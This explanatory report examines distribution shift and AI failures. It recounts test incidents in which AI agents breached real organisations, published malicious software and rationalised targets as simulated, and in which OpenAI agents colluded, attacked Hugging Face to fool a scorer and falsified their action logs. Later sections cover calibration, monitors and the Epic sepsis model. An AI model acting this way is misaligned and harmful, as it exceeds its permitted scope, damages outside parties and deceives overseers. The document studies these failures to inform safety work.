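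A model may also behave worse if it concludes that its surroundings aren't real. In September 2026, Anthropic described a simulated hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope. Its model Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outside organisation's system, in 82% of runs. In 76% of those harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated in its reasoning. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but treated anyone it encountered as a bot or an actor. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, acted harmfully in 31% and 33% of runs, and only when they had stated that the environment was simulated.

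They were right about that, which makes the result hard to interpret. An automated tester played the other people in the exercise, and its messages may have given the simulation away. It also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. The exercise cannot show what the models would do if they were convinced that their surroundings were real.

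### Real organisations breached during tests

Anthropic built the exercise after its models attacked real organisations in tests that the company thought were sealed off from the internet. It discovered the attacks in July 2026, when it searched its records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. The search followed OpenAI's disclosure that its own agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

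The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew it. Anthropic had also left out the filters that normally block hacking, since it wanted to measure what the models could do. Its instructions did not limit where the models could look.

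The table combines the July account with the longer one from September. A model's "assumption" here is whatever best fits its written reasoning and its actions.

| Model | Apparent assumption | Harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target was part of the exercise | Took credentials and several hundred rows of data, and deleted user records | The model lost access |
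| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | The internet it had reached was simulated | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered one company's database | The session timed out while the model was preparing more malicious software |
| Unreleased research model (one run) | The internet it had reached was a replica | Broke into one company's application | The model concluded that its target was real and stopped |

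Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 case the most serious in its effects. It believes that the 15 systems in the Mythos 5 case all belonged to security companies that install new software to inspect it. The public library that hosted the malicious software removed it within an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable, so it could no longer finish the exercise. A fault in the test software stopped it from aborting, and it tried to give up seven more times. It eventually got into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity.

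Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it first found transcripts suggesting that a model had internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the changes the company made before resuming the tests. A monitor now blocks an action and ends the run if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online. Outside testers have to verify that the environment is sealed, check that each exercise has a solution, and specify which systems the model may touch. They also have to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open.

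### Why the models carried on

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had given the models false information and thought they had arguably been reasonable to mistake real systems for simulated ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also attributes the incidents to a false statement that the models accepted.

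Operator error explains how the models got online, and Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened in a sealed environment. Poor test design also made the models' mistakes more likely, since one fictional company shared a name with a real one. But the operators are harder to blame for what the models did after seeing strong signs that their targets were real. A similar case occurred without a misconfiguration. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of its tests, where the model was meant to have internet access.

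Distribution shift is a second possible explanation. Many of Claude's training tasks use imitation websites and applications, so a model that assumed it was in a simulation would usually have been right under p0. That assumption was wrong in a test that was accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic suggests that its models may be biased towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's tests before release had also never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope.

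The training records only partly support this explanation. In the tasks where the excuse was most common, it became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on, so training does not seem to have rewarded it consistently. Mythos 5 could also recognise the evidence it dismissed. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of information that the original had received from the systems it was using, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of these to come from real systems, whereas the original had clearly treated only about 1% as real in its reasoning. Something in the longer run had changed how the model interpreted these inputs, since they were familiar enough for it to interpret individually.

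To find out what would have stopped the models, the researchers cut each transcript just before a harmful step, added information, and ran the model again from there.

| Model | Added information | Reruns in which the model went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | 0%, though 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
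| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

With signs that the target was real, the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead just as often, which suggests that a false assumption was not the only problem. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was real stopped it. Opus 4.7 already treated its target as real, so more evidence of that made no difference. It did respond to signs about permission, which it had rarely raised on its own. It answered yes 75% of the time when the researchers asked whether it had authorisation, but when they then asked who had granted it, it acknowledged every time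 that it had no permission.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a readiness to risk harm for the sake of a narrow task. It also regrets relying in July on the models' stated beliefs. Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions were often inconsistent. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

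The model's own earlier actions seem to have made the bias worse. Soon after Mythos 5 decided to publish the malicious software, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in up to 88% of its answers to the researchers. That figure fell to about 15% by the 250th action and was close to zero when the model published the software, around the 1,400th. Reminders of the task's limits also wore off. The model stopped 90% of the time when the researchers reminded it immediately before a harmful step, but 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. This resembles the compounding that Ross and Bagnell described, because each action becomes part of the input for the next and takes the agent further from the point where it would have stopped.

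Anthropic also has some evidence about the role of training. It had trained a version of Mythos 5 partly on deliberately impossible tasks, where the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Employees found a version without these tasks more usable, and the company released that one, which it now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. A version trained on a wider set of such tasks averaged 2.8, and the released model averaged 4.1. The experiment does not separate the effect of distribution shift from that of a badly chosen objective, because the extra tasks both exposed the model to a situation its other training had seldom covered and changed what it was rewarded for.

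No single explanation covers all of these runs. Operator error gave the models access to the internet, and training in simulations may well explain why Mythos 5 and the research model so quickly assumed they were in another one. But Mythos 5 continued despite having good reason to doubt this, and Opus 4.7 continued without making the assumption at all, so misalignment better explains why they carried on. Mythos 5's behaviour could be either misalignment or a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, depending on what it knew, and the experiments only partly settle that. Either way, the breaches were accidents because neither Anthropic nor Irregular wanted them, although both could have prevented them.

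Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models did the damage. The company used other language models to classify most of the outputs and could not check them all by hand. The reruns also began from transcripts that already contained bad behaviour, which may have encouraged more of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees now have much the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors and can publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, gives METR's view of a related document, Anthropic's August risk report. The reviewers worked only from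 that report, under earlier terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication, so their review is not an independent check on the account of the breaches.

### Smaller incidents on live websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes further cases, which the company considers much less severe. Some show how easily an agent can cross from a practice environment into the real world. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, an unreleased model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Several times in the same test, when the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, the model went to the government's actual website and submitted the real form.

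In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model used its form to send the police a false tip about seeing someone near the scene. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports Anthropic's view that the model seemed to be producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage, but Anthropic did not find it until 28 September, more than two months after the model sent it. Anthropic has since extended its cutoff of live internet access to all its internal tests.

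### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack that prompted Anthropic's search came from some of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI was running in July 2026 on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents were trying to achieve. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

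OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks without solving it. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in unintended ways, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications.

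Distribution shift explains little of this. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task, but over 90% of those active on the board during the attack joined in. Their behaviour looks more like reward hacking. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, but the agents pursued a passing score, and more varied test conditions would not have corrected that.

However, some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help other agents cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". An agent pursuing only its own score would have had little reason to do this, so training may also have produced a goal that nobody had specified, as in goal misgeneralisation. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and focused on a single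 week of activity, and their work did not cover the agents' training.

An experiment at Anthropic gives some support to the view that the training objective was at fault. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 tasks that a model could pass by cheating, then put it in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic reports that this model attacked the simulated platform in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. All nine models faced the same unfamiliar and impossible task, so the difference came from what training had rewarded. However, the simulation was much simpler than the real attack, and OpenAI's agents were trained differently.

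## Why neither the model nor its operators notice the failure

Anthropic took more than six months to discover that one of its models had broken into an outside organisation's machine in January 2026. Two checks should catch an error sooner. The model can signal that its output may be wrong, and a person can spot the mistake. Distribution shift weakens the model's signal, and often human review as well, because people use that signal to decide where to look.

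### Calibration

Most classifiers output a probability for each possible answer, and the probability of the answer they select serves as their confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For every level of confidence c,

Pr[correct | confidence = c] = c

so a calibrated model is right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. The usual measure of departures from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). A developer sorts n test cases into bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin b with the share of correct answers there:

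ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, acc(b) is the share the model got right, and conf(b) is its average confidence. In the invented example below, the cases become harder but the model's confidence stays the same.

| Cases | Average confidence | Correct before the shift | Correct after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 94% | 70% |
| 500 | 70% | 72% | 50% |
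| ECE | | 1.5 points | 22.5 points |

A low ECE does not make a model's confidence useful. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every case has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to choose which cases to check. Calculating the ECE for a deployment also requires the correct answers there, which the developer usually lacks.

A model's confidence can stay high on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a simple model separates two classes by a single number x and reports the probability of the second class as 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)). All the training cases lie between −2 and 2. At x = 2, the edge of the training data, the model is 98.2% confident. At x = 10, far from any training case, its confidence is above 99.9999%. Its confidence depends on the distance from the boundary between the classes, and an unfamiliar input can be far from that boundary. Deep networks are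 more complicated, but Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, notes that they too tend to make overconfident predictions in unseen situations instead of abstaining.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard early evidence that calibration worsens under shift. It compares several ways of estimating confidence on image, text and advertising data. As image corruption became more severe, accuracy fell and calibration generally got worse. One common remedy, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by a constant chosen to calibrate the model on held-out data. It worked well on ordinary test data but fell short under shift, because a constant that suits p0 need not suit p*. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models worked better under shift.

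Language models can also be badly miscalibrated on difficult questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) asked models expert-level questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. The first models tested answered fewer than one question in ten correctly, and their calibration errors, on a variant of ECE that squares the gaps, were all above 70 points. These results overstate the problem in ordinary use because the organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed. Newer models have also since outperformed the ones tested. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason for such overconfidence. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty.

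### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Confidence concerns the answer. An out-of-distribution detector instead scores the input by how little it resembles the training data, and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The simplest detectors use low confidence as the score and so inherit the problem just described. Others use distance. A network converts each input x into a list of internal features, f(x), before it produces an answer. The detector records the average features μ_k of each class k in the training data and scores a new input by its distance from the nearest average:

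s(x) = min over k of (f(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_k)

The matrix Σ describes how the features normally vary, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where the training examples hardly differ. Developers often set the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of ordinary inputs.

Unlike confidence alone, the distance can reveal whether a model is unsure because an input lies between two familiar classes or because it resembles nothing in the training data. Corbière proposes a measure that captures both kinds of uncertainty, since a car needs to detect its ordinary misclassifications as well as unfamiliar objects.

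Detectors miss some unfamiliar inputs because the network does not compute the features that make them unfamiliar. For example, the Covid-19 model that used the space above patients' shoulders could compute much the same features for a healthy patient X-rayed in an unusual position as for its Covid cases. A detector built on those features would not flag the X-ray. In other cases, every part of the input is familiar and only the combination is new, as when the coin in CoinRun appears in the middle of a level. A detector that uses only inputs cannot detect concept shift, in which the correct answer changes but the input does not.

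Modelling the training data more fully does not reliably help detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of image they had trained on.

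Detectors also raise false alarms, which can far outnumber the true ones when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, fewer than 2% of its flags will be right. An operator who has to review every flag may soon stop looking carefully.

A detector is still useful if the system can respond to its warnings. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, built a hospital model called COMPOSER that marks unfamiliar patients as indeterminate instead of making a prediction. The unfamiliarity may come from a change in the patients or from missing or incorrect data.

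### Monitoring a stream of inputs

A single input may look ordinary even though the inputs as a whole have changed, for example when a camera slowly gets dirty. Runtime monitors check for such changes while a system is running. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tests one on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway.

Their monitor trains a small neural network to tell new samples from old ones. If nothing has changed, the network can do no better than guess. After n guesses, of which S were right, the monitor calculates

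M = e^S / ((1 + e) / 2)^n

M starts at 1. Each right guess multiplies it by about 1.46 and each wrong guess by about 0.54. For a network that is only guessing, these factors average to 1, so M is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its current value. By Doob's inequality, the chance that M ever reaches a threshold C is at most 1/C. With an alarm at 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

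The alarm came after an average of about 15 samples when the researchers added noise to the camera images, and about 22 when they moved the aircraft to a new airport. An older martingale method needed 38 and 63 samples. Neither method raised a false alarm in 100 trials. Hindy and colleagues ran two monitors at once, one on the images and one on the system's outputs. A worn camera should change only the images, while a new airport should change both, so the pattern of alarms suggests what has gone wrong.

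Under this formula, even a network that always guesses right needs 13 samples to bring M to 100, and the system handles those cases without a warning. A network that guesses right 70% of the time typically needs nearly 60. Below about 62%, M tends to shrink, and a subtle shift may never set off the alarm. A single dangerous input will not set it off either. An alarm also indicates only that something has changed, and Nguyen and colleagues found that many changes that trigger a statistical test do little harm.

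### When to hand a case to a person

If a model's confidence is reliable, a simple rule determines when it should defer to a person. Let p be the probability that the model is wrong, C the cost of an error and c the cost of deferring. Keeping the case costs p × C on average, so the system should defer when

p × C > c, or equivalently p > c / C

Suppose an error causes a loss of 100 and deferring causes a loss of 1. The system should then defer when the probability of error is above 1%. If a shift raises the true probability to 20% while the model's estimate stays at 0.5%, the system doesn't defer, and the expected loss is 20 instead of 1. Overestimating the risk does much less harm. If the model's estimate is 2% and the true probability is 0.5%, the system defers needlessly, and the loss is 1 instead of an expected 0.5.

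This rule can fail even when the model is well calibrated on average. Suppose a model reports a 0.5% chance of error in every case. Under p0, that is correct for 99% of cases, but the true chance for the other 1% is 20%. The model's expected calibration error is only about 0.2 percentage points. If those harder cases make up 30% of the deployment, they add an average loss of 6 per case handled, compared with 0.3 if the system had deferred them all.

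The rule also assumes the person is never wrong. If the person is wrong 5% of the time, deferring has an expected loss of 6 (1 for their time and 5 for their errors), so the threshold rises from 1% to 6%.

### Reviewers who agree with the machine

Human review adds much less protection if it is not independent of the model. Suppose a model gets 10% of cases wrong and a careful reviewer would miss a tenth of those errors. Then 1% of cases end in an uncaught error. If the reviewer instead accepts nine outputs in ten without really checking them, uncaught errors rise to 9.1% of cases. If a distribution shift then triples the model's error rate, the uncaught errors triple as well.

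People tend to accept such outputs. Automation bias is the tendency to treat what a machine produces as more objective and accurate than it is. Anchoring bias is the tendency to stay close to a suggested answer. Hoffmann thinks both probably contributed to a case in the United Kingdom, where immigrants had to pass an English test run by ETS. To catch people who sat the test for others, ETS used software that looked for the same voice on several recordings. A flagged test counted as invalid only if two staff members agreed.

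According to Hoffmann, the software flagged 97% of the recordings over three years. The reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and classed all the others as questionable. The government relied on the results to cancel thousands of visas and begin deportations. These figures do not show how many test-takers cheated, or whether the software failed because of a distribution shift. But a flag that applies to nearly everyone carries almost no information, and nobody seems to have acted on that. Each reviewer judged one recording at a time, but the anomaly was visible only in a count of all the flags.

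Some people have reasons to follow a system even when they doubt it. NarxCare, a tool used by American doctors and pharmacists, scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score should only inform decisions, but many states require doctors to consult the tool, and in some the police can see its data without a warrant. Hoffmann reports that doctors who fear losing their licence rely heavily on the scores, and that some patients with chronic pain struggle to get medicine they need.

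Passive supervision is harder still. A driver watching a partly automated car may have nothing to do for hours, and people are bad at staying alert in such conditions, as the safety driver's behaviour at Tempe illustrates. American road-safety investigators found many crashes in which the automated system had handed over control less than a second before impact, too late for even an attentive driver to respond.

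It is also hard to train people out of these habits. Explaining a model's output sometimes makes people rely on it more. People who understand AI better rely on it less, but they can then reject good recommendations and make worse decisions overall. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) adds that operators can find it extremely hard to foresee which changes will hurt a system's performance.

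### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Too many warnings can be as bad as too few, because staff who keep responding to false alarms begin to ignore warnings, a problem hospitals call alert fatigue. Alert fatigue was a central worry about the Epic sepsis model, the best-documented case of a widely used medical model performing far worse than its developer had reported.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems sells the record-keeping software that more than half of American hospitals and health systems use. Its sepsis model uses a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. The model is a form of logistic regression, which is much simpler than deep learning. Epic built it with data from 405,000 patient encounters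 at three healthcare organisations and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was the first large independent test to attract wide attention. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The researchers counted an alert when the score reached 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

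| Measure | Result at Michigan |
|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 |
| Stays with sepsis that the model flagged | 33% |
| All stays that the model flagged | 18% |
| Flagged stays in which the patient had sepsis | 12% |

Staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, 60% of the patients the model missed received antibiotics in time anyway. The model would be most useful for patients whom doctors did not treat in time. It flagged 183 of these, roughly one in five, and missed about 680.

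Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had used a low threshold suited to a rapid-response team, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms for ordinary doctors and nurses. It also said the model would probably have identified those 183 patients if used in real time. Epic is right that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also have caught even fewer than a third of the cases and delayed the alerts. Nor would it change the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients and does not depend on any threshold. EHRIntelligence's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness* describes another study in which the model was more accurate than three simpler scoring systems at high thresholds, but was less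 timely and missed more cases.

### How much of the shortfall was shift

Distribution shift is an obvious explanation for the fall in AUC from at least 0.76 to 0.63, because Michigan was not among the organisations that supplied Epic's data. But Epic and the Michigan team had also measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health-policy institute (IHPI), that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted.

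*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the timing matters. The study used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only the time cut-off for which scores to count, keeping the model, the patients and the definition of sepsis fixed.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
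| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With every score included, the model did better at Michigan than Epic had claimed. Counting only the scores from before the onset of sepsis lowered the AUC by 0.25, more than the gap between Epic's figures and the 2021 result. Before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the model was no better than guessing. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

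The model seems to have relied on clinicians' suspicions. Its inputs included orders for antibiotics, which doctors give to patients they think may have an infection. Kamran and colleagues compared it with a simple model that used only data such as vital signs, nurses' scores and past visits. When they excluded everything after the first sign of treatment, the simple model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 and Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Part of the fall in Epic's AUC therefore comes from having less information early in a stay, and the rest plausibly from losing the clues that doctors had left in the record. This resembles the chest-tube shortcut, in which a model recognises the treatment instead of the disease.

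Timing is therefore the most likely main cause of the shortfall at Michigan. Exactly how much distribution shift contributed is unclear, because none of the three cut-offs matches Epic's procedure, Kamran and colleagues did not test the effect of billing codes, and a model trained at Michigan might have scored higher than 0.87 on the easiest version of the task.

Differences between hospitals are better evidence that shift contributes. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. That may be partly because sepsis is harder to recognise in very sick people. Jensen and colleagues point out that a new setting can make a task harder even for an ideal system, so a lower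 score does not prove that a model has failed to adapt.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* isolates change over time in another sepsis model, used for intensive care. It compares the model's results for patients admitted in 2008–2010, the period of its training data, with those for 2017–2019. Among 100 later patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than its earlier performance suggested. This decline matters, but it is much smaller than the effect of the cut-off at Michigan.

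### Alerts during the pandemic

The spread of Covid-19 in 2020 was a much more abrupt shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the alerts from Epic's model three weeks before and three weeks after each hospital's first Covid-19 case. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients afterward, but the model produced 43% more alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

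Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient. The nurses noticed the change because the alerts interrupted their work. A shift that made the model miss more patients would have produced fewer alerts and perhaps no complaints.

Even so, it is unclear whether the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have warranted an alert. The study counted alerts but did not check whether they were correct. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients with Covid-19 about as well as other patients, despite the large difference in alerts. A general rise in scores can make a fixed threshold unworkable by pushing more patients over it, but leave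 the AUC unchanged because the patients stay in the same order. Even accurate alerts might have been of limited use, because many hospitals designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that uses a different technique, based on decision trees, and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

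This large improvement suggests that Epic fixed much of the dependence on doctors' actions. The researchers had no unadjusted version to compare, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from adapting the model to local patients. Differences between hospitals also remained. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many more patients than it expected.

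False alarms also remain common. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), shows how the usual way of scoring such models can hide these false alarms. The new version's AUC was 0.86 when the evaluation used each patient's highest score before sepsis, but 0.62 when it treated every score as a separate prediction, which is closer to what a nurse sees during a shift.

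The definition of sepsis in the 2026 validation also counts only patients who had a body-fluid culture and received antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, it can help the patient meet the definition, and the alert is then counted as correct. A patient whom both the model and the staff overlooked may not be counted as a case. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals switched versions, which makes a large distortion less likely. They did not measure whether the new version saved lives. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the original.

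## When an error becomes a disaster

A false sepsis alarm usually wastes a few minutes of a nurse's time, and most errors under distribution shift do similarly limited harm. They affect one case, and somebody can often correct them. An error becomes a disaster only if it either does enormous damage by itself or happens in a great many places at once, and nobody stops the damage in time.

### Five factors in expected harm

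In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two specialists in safety-critical computing, describe risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. For errors under shift, the frequency depends on four things, which gives five factors in all:

expected harm = N × P(shift) × P(error | shift) × P(not caught | error under shift) × S

Here N is the number of uses in a given period and S is the average severity of an uncaught error. The formula leaves out the additional harm from errors that happen without any shift. The table applies the formula to two invented systems.

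| | Invoice checker | Power-grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 10 million | 1,000 |
| Chance of shift in each use | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of error given shift | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that nobody catches the error | 5% | 10% |
| Uncaught errors per year | 500 | 0.01 |
| Loss from each uncaught error | $1,000 | $10 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $500,000 | $100 million |

The grid controller's expected loss is 200 times the invoice checker's, though it would cause an accident only about once a century. Its operator would have an 82% chance of seeing no accident in 20 years, while the company with the invoice checker has hundreds of errors a year to learn from.

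One change in conditions can raise several factors together. If a shift also makes the model's confidence unreliable, the share of errors that nobody catches might rise from 5% to 50%. The invoice checker's losses would then be ten times as high, even if it made no more errors than before. An estimate based on the 5% measured in normal conditions would be too low.

### One model at a thousand sites

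Expected harm is an average, so it doesn't show whether failures come one at a time or all at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have an AI system with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, 10 systems will fail, give or take 3. Now suppose all the hospitals run the same model, and there is a 1% chance of a change in conditions that makes it fail everywhere. The average is still 10 failures, but there is now a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000.

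Most real cases lie somewhere between these two. If n sites each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two sites' failures, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√( n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

| Correlation between sites (ρ) | Average number of failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

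Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice at any pair of hospitals, more than triples the spread.

Simultaneous failures are worse than the same number spread over time because the affected hospitals all need help at once. If the other hospitals can cover for up to 50 that fail, independent failures will practically never exceed that limit. Failures caused by the shared model will exceed it about once a century, and each failure will then do more harm because no hospital has capacity to spare.

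*AI Accidents*, by Arnold and Toner (2021) of Georgetown University's CSET, lists the use of one model in many places as a risk factor for severe accidents. Its example is a fleet of self-driving cars that share one image-recognition algorithm, where a flaw could make any of the cars crash. But a shared flaw causes simultaneous failures only if the conditions that trigger it also occur everywhere at about the same time. Covid-19 reached hospitals all over the world within months, whereas snow in one city would affect only the cars there. A software update can also cause simultaneous failures. In one of the report's fictional scenarios, a company updates all its driverless taxis to brake for human faces. The taxis then stop suddenly for a singer's face in advertisements on city buses, quickly causing thousands of collisions.

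Sharing a model also has advantages. One correction can fix the model at every site, and the first failure can alert operators at the other sites. These advantages are greatest when harm develops slowly and smallest when the sites fail within minutes of each other.

### How similar language models' mistakes are

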